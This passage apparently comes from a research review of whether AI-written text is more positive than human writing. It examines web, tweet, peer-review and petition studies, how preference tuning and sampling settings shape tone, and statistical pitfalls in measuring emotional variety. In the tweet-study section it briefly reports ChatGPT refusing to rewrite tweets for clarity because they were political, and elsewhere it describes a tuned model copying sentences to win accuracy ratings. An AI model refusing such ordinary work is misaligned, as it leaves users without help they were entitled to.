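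The size of the increase would help test these explanations. If human pages stayed 34% positive while AI pages, at 70% positive, grew from none to 35% of all pages, the overall positive share would rise from 34% to about 47%. A much smaller rise would suggest that AI pages mostly replaced human pages that were already positive, or that human pages became less positive. A correlation isn't enough to tell, because it measures how closely two series move together, not how far either moves.

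The correlation between AI text and positivity could also arise simply because both increased over the same period. Any two quantities that rise steadily together are highly correlated, even if they are unrelated, and AI text increased greatly between 2022 and 2025. The p-value does not rule this out, because the usual calculation treats the months as independent, whereas one month's web usually resembles the next. Comparing changes from month to month would be a stricter test. If positivity tended to jump in the months when AI text jumped, a shared long-term trend would be a less likely explanation.

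In a survey of 303 US adults for the same study, 72% agreed at least somewhat that AI was making online writing feel "increasingly sanitized and artificially cheerful". This statement combines two claims, since sanitised writing could be neutral, and the analysis of web pages tested only whether they became more positive. Public opinion is also a poor guide to how the web has changed. In the survey, 83% agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing, but the researchers found no statistically significant evidence of this.

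### Tweets from two elections

Comparing only two dates gives even weaker evidence, because there is no monthly data in between. *Detecting Effects of AI-Mediated Communication on Language Complexity and Sentiment* (Sussman and Carter, 2025) compared 970,919 tweets from 2020 with 20,000 from 2024. All of them mentioned Donald Trump or his campaign and were posted between 15 October and 8 November, around the presidential elections. Average polarity rose by 163.4%, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that more people were using AI to write.

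The percentage increase is large because the 2020 average was close to zero. Polarity rose from 0.044 to 0.115, a gain of only 0.071. The same gain would have been an increase of 24% from a starting value of 0.30, or 710% from 0.01. Zero polarity means neutral, not an absence of something, so a percentage of the starting value has no useful meaning. The effect size, d, was 0.281, which is usually considered small, although the paper calls it moderate.

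A few words could produce a change of this size. The paper used both TextBlob and VADER, and its polarity figures appear to come from TextBlob, which scores "Make America Great Again" at 0.8 because of the word "great". If 9 in every 100 tweets had consisted of only this slogan instead of text that scored zero, average polarity would have been 0.072 higher. The 2024 tweets did have an extra cluster of scores between 0.5 and 0.8, which could reflect more AI-written praise or more campaign slogans.

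The year 2020 is also an unusual baseline. It was the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and one of the tweets printed in the paper complains about delays to relief for small businesses. Trump lost that election and won the next one, and both samples include the days after the vote, when winners celebrate. The platform changed owners between the elections, and many users left or joined. Sussman and Carter acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of AI from those of changes in politics or the audience.

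The study didn't run an AI detector on the tweets, so the number that involved AI is unknown. If human-written tweets still averaged 0.044 and AI-written ones averaged 0.30, about 28% of the 2024 tweets would have to be AI-written to produce that year's average. If the AI-written ones averaged only 0.15, the share would have to be 67%.

Other details of the results fit AI rewriting poorly. The Warwick study suggests that tweets rephrased by a model should be more neutral and more alike. In 2024, however, the share of neutral tweets fell from 62.9% to 49.4%, and the standard deviation rose from 0.254 to 0.284. The abstract gives different figures for the neutral share, but they also show a fall, from 54.8% to 39.8%. The share of strongly positive tweets nearly doubled, from 4.4% to 8.1%, while the share of strongly negative ones hardly changed.

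The researchers' other main evidence was that extreme readability scores had disappeared. The highest score fell from 575 in 2020 to 51 in 2024, which they took as a sign of more standardised writing. But the 2020 sample was almost 49 times as large, and a larger sample is far more likely to contain a few bizarre tweets. A fairer comparison would have used the highest score among 20,000 tweets drawn at random from the 2020 set.

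To see how AI might change a tweet, Sussman and Carter also asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite some of the 2020 tweets for clarity and engagement. One accused Trump of "hate and division". The new version kept the accusation but was more positive because it ended with a call for "unity and leadership that puts America first". ChatGPT refused to rewrite other tweets because they were political, which may have limited its use for tweets like those in the study.

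### Peer reviews and petitions

Better evidence on published text comes from studies that hold more things constant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* looked at about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2026, each with one review by a person and one by a language model, according to a Pangram detector. The models' reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the people's reviews. Both groups reviewed the same papers, so the subject can't explain the gap.

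The difference of 0.30 is about 7%, although the paper describes it as 10% in one place and as a full point in another. It reflects reviewers' verdicts rather than the sentiment of their wording, since a reviewer can recommend a submission in dry language or reject it politely. Reviewers who break the rules by using AI may be more lenient in any case, perhaps because they have read the submission less carefully. The result supports a modest tendency towards favourable judgements.

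A natural experiment on the petition site Change.org comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. In 2023 the site introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses this delay to estimate the tool's effects.

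Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose positive wording rose by 3 percentage points in the countries with the tool and by 1 point in Australia over the same weeks. The researchers would attribute the extra 2 points to the tool, assuming the countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. News events and seasonal moods that affect all four countries cancel out. The method doesn't require a detector because it measures the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not each person used it.

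With this method, Corpus and colleagues found that access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, an increase of 49%, and made petitions more similar to one another. People often used "stop" and "let" in titles before the tool was introduced, but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent afterwards. A petition to establish protection for a wood sounds more positive than one to stop felling there, even though both make the same demand.

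They also compared VADER sentiment scores for 237,020 petitions from before the tool with scores for 182,229 from after all four countries had it, leaving out the eleven weeks when access differed between countries. The positive share of the average sentence rose and the neutral share fell, while the negative share became more concentrated around 0.1. This fits a higher average sentiment and a move away from neutrality, but the comparison did not use difference-in-differences, and changes in petition topics or in the news could have contributed. Applying difference-in-differences to VADER scores from those eleven weeks would show how much of the rise came from the tool.

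## What in training could make models write positively

A chat model's tone could come from any stage of its development. Developers collect and filter a huge body of text, train a base model on it, train that model again on example answers, and then adjust it using ratings of its answers. The tone also depends on what users ask for.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared book reviews written by models from several of these stages. Each model wrote up to ten reviews of each of 742 books, which also had ten human reviews each from Goodreads. A classifier labelled each review positive or negative. The table gives the share of books whose reviews were all positive (an average above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1).

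| Writer | Training | Books with only positive reviews | Implied share of positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 2.8% | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | Base model | 5.9% | 75% |
| Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 plus example conversations | 44.7% | 92% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 2 plus example answers and preference tuning | 82.1% | 98% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the third. If every review had a 70% chance of being positive, ten out of ten would be positive for 2.8% of books (0.7 to the power of 10). Because some books are better liked than others, the figures in the last column are upper limits. They show that the base model was probably only a little more positive than people, while both models with further training were much more so.

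### The training text and its filtering

Human language leans positive, so the text a base model learns from does too. A model that reproduced that text perfectly would be exactly as positive as people, so the lean can explain a positivity bias only if the model carries tone from one kind of text into another. For example, a model that has seen many advertisements might write news that is slightly too cheerful and advertisements that are slightly too flat.

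The news study by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues is consistent with a small effect of this kind. The six models it tested (four sizes of LLaMA, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B) had no instruction training or preference tuning, so neither can explain why they produced fewer angry, disgusted and fearful texts than the journalists did.

The Russian film reviews support the same conclusion. Margolina trained ruGPT3Large without preference tuning, and both her version and the original did best at positive text, so the tendency probably predates her training. A later paper from the same project, *Написанный vs сгенерированный текст* ("Written vs generated text", 2024), describes three trained versions of the model. One used reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind much preference tuning, but the researchers analysed reviews from the version with ordinary training because it performed best. The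 2023 comparison by Margolina and Kolmogorova probably used that version too.

Evidence from brain scans is less direct. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal representations of ten positive and ten negative words with the brain activity of five people who read them. The match was close for the positive words, which the paper suggests may be because models learned from more positive text. But twenty words is a very small sample, and the result could also reflect how consistently people's brains respond to each kind of word.

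Filtering the training data could also make models write more positively. Developers often remove toxic (rude or disrespectful) text before training. This should reduce anger and disgust more than sadness, since sad texts are rarely rude, and it wouldn't necessarily increase joy. The news results only partly fit this explanation, because fear also fell, and frightening news isn't usually rude.

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest filtering of the training text as a cause of the LLaMA models' positivity but did not test it. Filtering can't be the only influence, because Meta filtered the text in the same way for all four models, yet the share of texts expressing disgust rose from 7.2% for the smallest to 8.3% for the largest. The journalists' share was 9.4%. Larger models may reproduce the variety of their training text better.

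### Example answers

A base model doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to other subjects, including a law on internet gambling, the governor of Florida and John McCain. Developers teach a model to answer by training it on requests paired with good answers. If most of those answers are warm and encouraging, the model should learn the tone along with the format, even if nobody rates the tone.

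The results for Vicuna seem to support this, since its share of books with only positive reviews was 44.7%, compared with 5.9% for the base model. But Vicuna was fine-tuned on about 125,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. ChatGPT had already been through preference tuning, so Vicuna may have learned a positive tone that preference tuning created in ChatGPT.

### How preference tuning enlarges a small preference

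Preference tuning rewards outputs that raters prefer. In a common version, raters see several answers to the same prompt and choose the best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give a formula for the best possible result of this training:

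new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the reward count for more.

Suppose a model gives a warm answer and a plain answer equally often, and raters prefer the warm one 60% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41, between the two scores. If β is 0.1, the warm answer becomes about 58 times as likely as the plain one, so it makes up 98% of answers. The table shows the share of warm answers for other values, starting from 50%.

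| How often raters prefer the warm answer | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Actual training usually falls short of this optimum, and raters also care about things like accuracy. But the calculation shows how a mild preference for positive text among raters could lead a model to write positively almost all the time.

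#### Rewarding positive text directly

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-2. Raters read a passage of fiction with four possible continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. After the model was tuned on 5,000 such choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's for 88% of passages. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model continued with lines such as "Hello, can I help you?", and the tuned model wrote that the constable stood up and smiled, "obviously pleased to see them".

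The ratings were noisy. The researchers made the same choice as the hired raters only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Evidently, a reward model can learn a consistent preference from people who often disagree.

These raters had instructions to reward happiness, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters favour it without being asked. A second experiment in the same paper, on summarising, is more relevant. The raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and none about copying, but the tuned model copied whole sentences 98% of the time when it summarised news. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and raters can check it quickly. Models could become warmer in a similar way if raters take warmth as a sign of a helpful answer.

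Wu and colleagues argue that people prefer positive text. The works they cite include the original paper on the Pollyanna hypothesis and the study of ten languages by Dodds, Clark and colleagues, but these are about the words people use, and neither tested which of two answers a rater would choose.

Too strong a reward for positivity may also change what a model writes about. According to a second-hand anecdote that appeared with *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, OpenAI researchers once overtrained a GPT model on a positive-sentiment reward. Its stories then ended up at wedding parties whatever the prompt. The plot usually got there plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. No published data support the anecdote, so it only illustrates what could happen.

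The design of the reward matters too. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a reward for film-review text that adds up word ratings from −4 to +4, divides the sum by 5 and limits the result to between −10 and +10. Without the limits, training collapsed. Because the reward depends only on individual words, not their context, "good" and "not good" would both receive 0.38 with VADER's rating of 1.9 for "good".

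### What comparisons of base and chat models show

The rise from 5.9% to 82.1% in the book reviews is strong evidence that the later stages of training made Llama 2 more positive. It's less clear how much each stage contributed. Llama 2 Chat had preference tuning and Vicuna did not, but Meta also used its own example answers to train Llama 2 Chat, so the gap between 44.7% and 82.1% combines the effects of both differences.

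The models in that comparison date from 2023, and newer comparisons of base and chat models have measured other aspects of style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human English on features that distinguish registers. This fits the idea that later training moves a model away from human writing, but it doesn't show whether that shift makes its writing more positive.

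The direction of tuning's effect may also depend on the company. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the chat version used none, while an OpenAI model used 14.03. The paper attributes the difference to the companies' preference tuning. The Llama result rests on only four dashes in ten essays, and em dashes don't measure positivity, but the difference is a reason not to assume that one company's tuning has the same effects as another's. On positivity, at least, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended in the same direction as Llama 2 Chat, and wrote only positive reviews for every book.

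Conjecture's post originally attributed the narrow range of answers from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, to preference tuning, but Conjecture later added a correction that the model had not had this training. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found more narrowing in that model, which OpenAI had trained on example answers, than in text-davinci-003, which did have preference tuning. Both posts are about how varied a model's answers are, so they don't rule out an effect on tone.

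### The request and the system prompt

Some of the positivity may come from the request. Wu and colleagues first asked for a "personalized review" of each book. When they instead asked the models to write as a particular celebrity, the share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1% for Llama 2 Chat, but only from 100% to 97.6% for GPT-4. Llama 2 Chat wrote very negative reviews when they asked it for negative ones. Training seems to set a default tone that a clear instruction can override.

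A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message, could have a similar effect. An instruction to be friendly and supportive should make answers more positive without any change to the model. The book-review experiments varied only the user's request, so they can't show how large this effect is. A system prompt could matter when a study takes its texts from a chatbot's website, where the company may have added instructions the researchers can't see.

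### Sampling settings and repetition penalties

A language model gives every next word a probability, and the software then chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, while sampling picks one at random according to those probabilities. A repetition penalty makes words that have already appeared less likely.

*Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025) measured how these settings affect emotional language. Its score is the proportion of emotion words in a text, counting joy, anger, fear and sadness together. Human-written texts averaged 0.38, and the table gives the scores for three base models.

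| Model | Greedy, no penalty | Greedy, with penalty | Sampling, no penalty | Sampling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| MPT 30B | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Greedy decoding without a repetition penalty often makes a base model repeat itself. In GPT-2's texts, only about one word in ten was new, compared with nearly two in three in texts by people. A text that keeps repeating a bland sentence contains few emotion words, so a researcher who used this setting could wrongly conclude that the model writes unemotionally.

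The chat versions of Mistral and MPT wrote no more emotional text than the base versions. With sampling and no penalty, they scored 0.36 and 0.34. Because the score combines positive and negative words, it can't show whether tuning changed the balance between them.

Repetition penalties vary a lot between studies. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues used a mild 1.1, while Margolina used 5 and also blocked repeated two-word sequences. Suppose "good" has a raw score of 4 as the next word and "superb" has 3. If "good" has already appeared, dividing by a penalty of 1.1 lowers its score to about 3.6, still above "superb", but dividing by 5 lowers it to 0.8. With the higher penalty, the model has to use new words for praise or criticism, which a sentiment tool may rate as stronger.

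Temperature, another setting, controls how strongly sampling favours likely words. A model that chooses a favourable word over an unfavourable one 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would choose it 64% of the time at 0.7, the temperature used in the news study, and 69% of the time at 0.5. A low temperature can therefore enlarge a small lean in the training text without any preference tuning. In news, where neutral text is most common, it could also make the output more neutral.

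But temperature doesn't explain most of the positivity in the book reviews. When Wu and colleagues raised the temperature, they still found a large gap between Llama 2 Chat and people. At a temperature of 1.5, with no other limit on word choice, only 51% of the model's reviews were coherent enough to pass their filter.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of these studies isolates a single cause. A better experiment would compare copies of one model saved after each stage of training. Some public models already form such a series. Ren and colleagues describe Mistral-7B-sft-beta as Mistral 7B trained further on example dialogues, and Zephyr-7B as that model with preference tuning added. GPT-3.5 wrote the dialogues, though, so a cleaner experiment would use dialogues written by people.

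Each copy would review the same products with the same star ratings, at the same length and with the same sampling settings. The base model would also need a few sample reviews to show it the task. Researchers could then repeat the preference tuning with pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers were equally positive. If this shrank the bias, raters' liking for pleasant answers would be a likely cause of it. To test filtering, they could train two small base models on the same text, removing the toxic parts for only one.

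## Whether human writing varies more in emotion

A model could match people's average tone and still write with less variety. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), a comparison of human and machine text in several languages, lists "large deviations in length, structure, style and emotions" among the signs of human writing. Its signs of machine writing include a formulaic structure and a neutral or positive tone. The list summarises differences that stood out but doesn't quantify them. Other studies have measured several kinds of variation, but few have measured variation in emotion directly.

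### Three kinds of variation

Emotion can vary between texts, as when one reviewer is delighted and the next is furious. It can also vary from sentence to sentence within a text. It can vary across categories too, so a writer who expresses anger, fear, sadness and joy has more variety than one who expresses only joy.

The two invented writers below have the same four sentence scores but arrange them differently.

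| Writer | Sentences in first text | Sentences in second text | Standard deviation between texts | Standard deviation within each text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6 | −0.6, −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.6, −0.6 | 0.6, −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

A researcher who gives each text a single score would find A highly varied and B completely uniform, although B's texts are more emotionally mixed. Neither standard deviation would change if A's second text expressed fear instead of anger, because both emotions are negative.

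One way to measure variety in emotion is to calculate the chance that two texts picked at random have the same emotion label, which equals the sum of the squared shares of the labels. A lower chance means more variety. In the news texts that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues labelled with Hartmann's classifier, the chance is 31% for the journalists, 33% for Mistral 7B and 35% for Falcon 7B. The journalists' texts were only slightly more varied, and the whole difference comes from the models' larger share of neutral texts.

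### Emotions in programming answers

The most direct comparison uses Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Comparing emotions in ChatGPT answers and human answers to the coding questions*, Fatahi, Vassileva and Roy compared human answers to 2,000 questions from the site with answers by ChatGPT-3.5. They chose programming because it is fairly unemotional, whereas reviews would have been full of strong human opinions. A classifier trained on tweets scored every answer for each of eleven emotions.

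ChatGPT's answers scored higher for joy and optimism, and the human answers scored higher for anger and disgust. Anticipation was the strongest emotion in both groups. Scores for anger, disgust and joy varied more among the human answers, but scores for anticipation, optimism and sadness varied by similar amounts in both groups.

The paper's significance tests are t-tests, which compare averages, so they do not confirm the difference in spread. Some of the samples were probably also small, since the plots of spread seem to cover only the answers in which the plotted emotion was the strongest. For anger, the paper reports a t-statistic of 6.27 and a p-value of about 0.0000013, which together imply about 26 degrees of freedom. That would mean the smaller group had at most 27 answers, too few for a precise estimate of spread.

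The paper also describes the range of emotions in two ways that seem to conflict. According to the abstract, people showed a broader emotional spectrum, but according to the discussion, they had a narrower range within each programming topic, mostly anger and disgust, while ChatGPT's answers ranged over optimism, sadness, joy, fear and anticipation. Both could be true if the abstract refers to variation between texts and the discussion refers to variation across categories of emotion. For example, anger scores can differ greatly between human answers even if anger and disgust are the only common emotions.

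Some of ChatGPT's emotional range may come from classifier errors, though. In the paper's examples, the classifier labelled a warning about insecure code as fear, and an apology for not finding a free add-on for Visual Studio as sadness. Most readers would probably see neither emotion in these answers. The example of human anger is more convincing because its writer calls a piece of documentation "crap".

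### Personality in hotel reviews

In *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) studied how much texts vary in the personality they suggest. They took 400 real and 400 fake hotel reviews written by people, all from Ott's collection, and added 400 written by ChatGPT-3.5. Software trained on social media posts then estimated 13 traits from each review, including age, empathy and emotional stability. On most traits, ChatGPT's scores varied less than those of either human group.

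Personality traits are not emotions, however. Emotional stability comes closest, but a calm writer can still be pleased or disappointed with a hotel. The software's trait estimates are also rough: when other researchers developed it, they correlated with people's questionnaire answers at only 0.35 to 0.43, and at 0.26 for empathy. The software can still detect that two groups of reviews differ, but it is less clear that a reader would call the difference one of personality.

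Giorgi and colleagues compared the groups using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. At any given score, the share of reviews that fall below it may differ between two groups, and the distance is the largest such difference. It runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that don't overlap. For emotional stability, the distance was 0.24 between ChatGPT's reviews and the real human reviews, compared with 0.07 between the real and fake human reviews.

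A large distance can come from a difference in averages as well as a difference in spread. If two groups have bell-shaped scores with the same average, and one has half the standard deviation of the other, the distance is 0.16. The distance is also 0.16 if the groups have equal spreads but their averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations. ChatGPT's reviews had higher average emotional stability, so the distance for that trait mixes the two effects. The evidence for a narrower spread comes from the shapes of the plotted scores.

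GPT-4's reviews were closer than GPT-3.5's to the human ones on some traits. When the researchers asked each model for 20 reviews of a hotel at once, the distance from the real reviews on empathy was 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.66 for GPT-3.5. For age, GPT-4's distance was 0.06, the same as between the two human groups. GPT-4 hardly improved on extraversion, where both models had a distance of 0.33. So a result for ChatGPT-3.5 may not apply even to the next model from the same company.

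### Emotional content and overall style

Two papers by the same researchers report different findings about emotion. The earlier one, *Human Variability vs. Machine Consistency* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2024), analysed 71,027 English texts from M4, a collection that pairs human texts with machine texts on the same subjects. The texts came from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and scientific abstracts. The five models were ChatGPT, an older GPT-3.5 model, Cohere, BLOOMZ and Dolly-v2.

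The researchers measured 250 features of each text, such as its number of unique words, depth of sentence structure and emotional content. They used principal component analysis to combine the features into two scales that capture as much of the variation as possible, and measured how far each group's texts lay from the group's centre. The table gives the results for people and three of the models, where higher numbers mean more variation.

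| Writer | WikiHow | Wikipedia | Reddit | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 167.20 | 296.75 | 50.67 | 4.70 |
| ChatGPT | 17.71 | 4.72 | 7.70 | 1.64 |
| Dolly-v2 | 33.69 | 34.57 | 12.94 | 9.10 |
| BLOOMZ | 25.00 | 25.66 | 14.23 | 9.74 |

People varied far more than the models on WikiHow, Wikipedia and Reddit. In scientific abstracts, Dolly-v2 and BLOOMZ varied about twice as much as people. The two scales capture only 28% of the variation in the features, and emotion is a tiny part of the feature set, so the table provides almost no evidence about emotional variety.

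The abstract of the 2024 paper also describes human writing as having "richer emotional content". This refers to higher average scores for the human texts than for the models' texts on a word list that covers joy, anger, fear and sadness, especially for the negative emotions. The result supports the claim that models express fewer negative emotions, but it doesn't show that human writing varies more in emotion, because a group of texts can have a high average without varying much.

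#### The larger study

In the later paper, from 2025, Zanotto and Aroyehun found much less difference in emotional content. They analysed 467,985 texts from RAID, which covers eight registers, including poetry, books, recipes and news. The average emotion score was 0.38 for people and between 0.37 and 0.39 for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The sampling settings mattered more, as the earlier comparison of base models showed.

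This weakens the claim that human writing is emotionally richer. The finding on negative emotion partly holds, since people still scored high on it and newer models tended to use fewer negative words, but some older models matched or exceeded the human level.

It is also unclear what the score measures. The paper defines it as the proportion of emotion words in a text, but a score of 0.38 would then mean that more than one word in three is an emotion word, which is implausible for news or recipes. Each word in the word list has an intensity rating, so the score may instead be the average intensity of the emotion words found in the text. A text with two emotion words could then score the same as one with twenty, and the near-equal averages would not show that people and models use emotional language equally often.

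The paper does not report how widely the emotion scores varied. It gives each average's standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts. The total of 467,985 texts is exactly 35 groups of 13,371, one written by people and 34 by models under different settings. The standard error for emotion is 0.001 for both people and ChatGPT. Multiplying by the square root of 13,371 gives a standard deviation of about 0.12, but because the standard errors are rounded, the true figure for each group could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.17. One group's scores could therefore vary nearly three times as much as the other's, and both standard errors would still round to 0.001.

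#### Variation in style as a whole

The 2025 paper again found that people's texts varied more overall, this time on ten features. But one of these was text length, whose standard deviation works out at about 320 words for people and 110 for ChatGPT. The researchers measured each text's distance from its group's average, but they don't mention putting the features on a common scale first. If they didn't, a difference of 100 words would count a thousand times as much as a difference of 0.1 in the emotion score, and the result would mostly reflect length.

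Length may also explain much of the 2024 result. The human texts in M4 averaged 706 words and punctuation marks, while the models' averages ranged from 187 to 412. Many of the 250 features are totals, such as the number of nouns or sentences, which grow with the text. Wikipedia articles can be a few lines or many pages long, so their totals vary widely. Scientific abstracts are all fairly short, and people varied less than two of the models when writing them.

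Zanotto and Aroyehun also measured variation with a trained model that represents a text's style independently of its content. On this measure, chat models varied about as much as people, and base models varied less. This result is a reason to be cautious about claiming that chat training generally makes a model's style more uniform.

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the claim about style. They compared human texts with texts from seven open chat models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, in five registers: spoken conversation, academic writing, online instructions, fiction and news. They cut every text to between 400 and 440 tokens so that differences in length could not create a difference in spread. They also wrote a separate prompt for each text from details of the human version, such as a news article's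 summary or a conversation's speakers and topics, so the models did not answer the same request repeatedly.

The researchers measured 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and nominalisations (nouns formed from other words, like "development"). They scaled each feature so that its variance in the human texts was 1, then added up the 67 variances. The human total is therefore about 67, and a lower total means less variety. The models generally had lower totals in four of the five registers, although Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 70B were within the human range for academic writing.

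In spoken conversation, the models varied more than people did. Nieth and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that real conversations are grammatically alike, with short clauses and many pronouns, while the models sometimes imitated speech and sometimes used the style of written prose. If so, the extra variety would mean the models failed to reproduce the register consistently.

Vocabulary may be another exception. In *Like a Human?*, Bagdasarov and Alves (2025) found that human scientific writing varied more in sentence structure, but the models' writing scored higher for word variability. Human writing does seem to vary more in grammar than model writing in most registers, but neither study measured emotion, which can vary even when grammar doesn't.

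The table shows which kinds of variation the main studies measured. None of them measured how emotion changes from sentence to sentence.

| Study | Between texts | Within a text | Across emotion categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatahi and colleagues | Scores for separate emotions | No | Strongest emotions by topic |
| Giorgi and colleagues | Estimated traits | No | No |
| Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2024 | 250 features combined | Similarity of meaning only | No |
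| Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025 | Ten features combined | Similarity of meaning only | No |
| Nieth and colleagues | 67 grammatical features | No | No |

The closest evidence on whether emotion varies within a text is a measure of how similar its sentences are in meaning. In the 2025 paper, the average similarity between two sentences of the same text was 0.30 for people and 0.37 to 0.38 for ChatGPT, so ChatGPT stayed closer to one subject. Its tone may also have been steadier, but this measure can't establish that, because a writer can change mood without changing the subject.

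### Short texts look more variable

When a tool averages word scores, as TextBlob does, short texts get more extreme results by chance. Suppose the scores of individual words have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the words in a text are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of words the tool recognises, which is 0.20 for 4 words and 0.08 for 25.

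Suppose people write the short texts and a model writes the long ones, and the true tone has a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. The variances add, so the measured standard deviation is √(0.20² + 0.10²), or 0.22, for the people and √(0.08² + 0.10²), or 0.13, for the model. The people appear to vary about 75% more, although the true variation is the same.

Something similar probably happened in the dialogues that Sandler and colleagues compared, since the human ones were about a fifth as long as the GPT-3.5 ones. The share of positive emotion words had a standard deviation of 2.59 percentage points for people and 2.00 for GPT-3.5. Removing the variation expected from chance at those lengths (about 2.0 and 0.9 points, as calculated earlier) leaves roughly 1.7 and 1.8, so the human dialogues no longer vary more. Sandler and colleagues argue that using percentages deals with the difference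 in length, but it does so only for the averages.

The effect can also work the other way. In M4 the human texts were longer, so averaged scores would make human writing look less variable than it is, while totals would make it look more variable. The simplest remedy is to cut all the texts to the same length, as Nieth and colleagues did. For word-based sentiment scores, researchers should also check that the tool recognises a similar number of words in each group.

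### One model against many authors

Human samples usually contain texts by many people, while a machine sample comes from one model and often from one prompt, so part of the spread in human samples comes from differences between people. Suppose the emotion scores of each person's texts have a standard deviation of 0.10 around that person's own average, and these averages have a standard deviation of 0.15. The pooled texts then have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.15²), or about 0.18. A model whose texts have a standard deviation of 0.10 would seem to vary only a little more than half as much as people, even though it varies as much as each individual person.

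For the hotel reviews, Giorgi and colleagues sent ChatGPT the same request for a positive 120-word review 20 times for each of 20 hotels, changing only the hotel's name. The 400 fake human reviews came from 400 different people, who differed in age, habits and ideas of a good hotel. A single model given a single request would probably not produce as wide a range of apparent ages and personalities.

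The Stack Overflow answers also came from many programmers. Zanotto and Aroyehun acknowledge that RAID doesn't identify its human authors, so they could not separate differences between authors from variation in each author's writing. Even Nieth and colleagues, who gave the models a different prompt for every text, compared each model with texts by many authors.

If thousands of hotel guests have the same chatbot write their reviews, one model's reviews replace those of many people, so it is relevant to compare the model's text with text pooled from many people. That comparison would need to use the varied requests that real guests make, since some would complain about the noise and others would mention their children. The pooled comparison is misleading only as evidence that a model has a narrower emotional range than a person does.

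A fair test of that second claim would compare a model's texts with many texts by the same person. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* uses a related method for style. It compares a model's continuation of a human text with the real next passage, then judges that difference against the normal difference between two consecutive passages of human text. Applied to sentiment, this method would show whether a model's tone differs from an author's by more than the author's own tone changes from one passage to the next.

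## How well a sentiment score identifies the author

Even if machine-written texts are more positive on average, most sentiment scores could have come from either a person or a machine. The difference in averages is therefore a poor guide for a teacher or editor judging a single suspicious essay or review.

### From a group difference to a single text

Suppose half the texts are machine-written. Suppose also that polarity scores for human and machine texts follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread, and that the machine average is d standard deviations higher. The best rule is to classify every text that scores above the midpoint between the two averages as machine-written. Each average is d/2 standard deviations from this cutoff, so the rule's accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

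AUC measures the same overlap without a cutoff. Here it is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. The machine score minus the human score averages d and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add, so AUC is Φ(d/√2).

| d | AUC | Best accuracy | Machine texts caught if the rule flags only 1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 54% | 2% |
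| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 66% | 6% |

With 1,000 texts in each group, a d of 0.2 would typically give a p-value below 0.00001. Guessing the author from the sentiment score would still be right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. More texts make researchers more certain that the averages differ, but they don't reduce the overlap between the groups.

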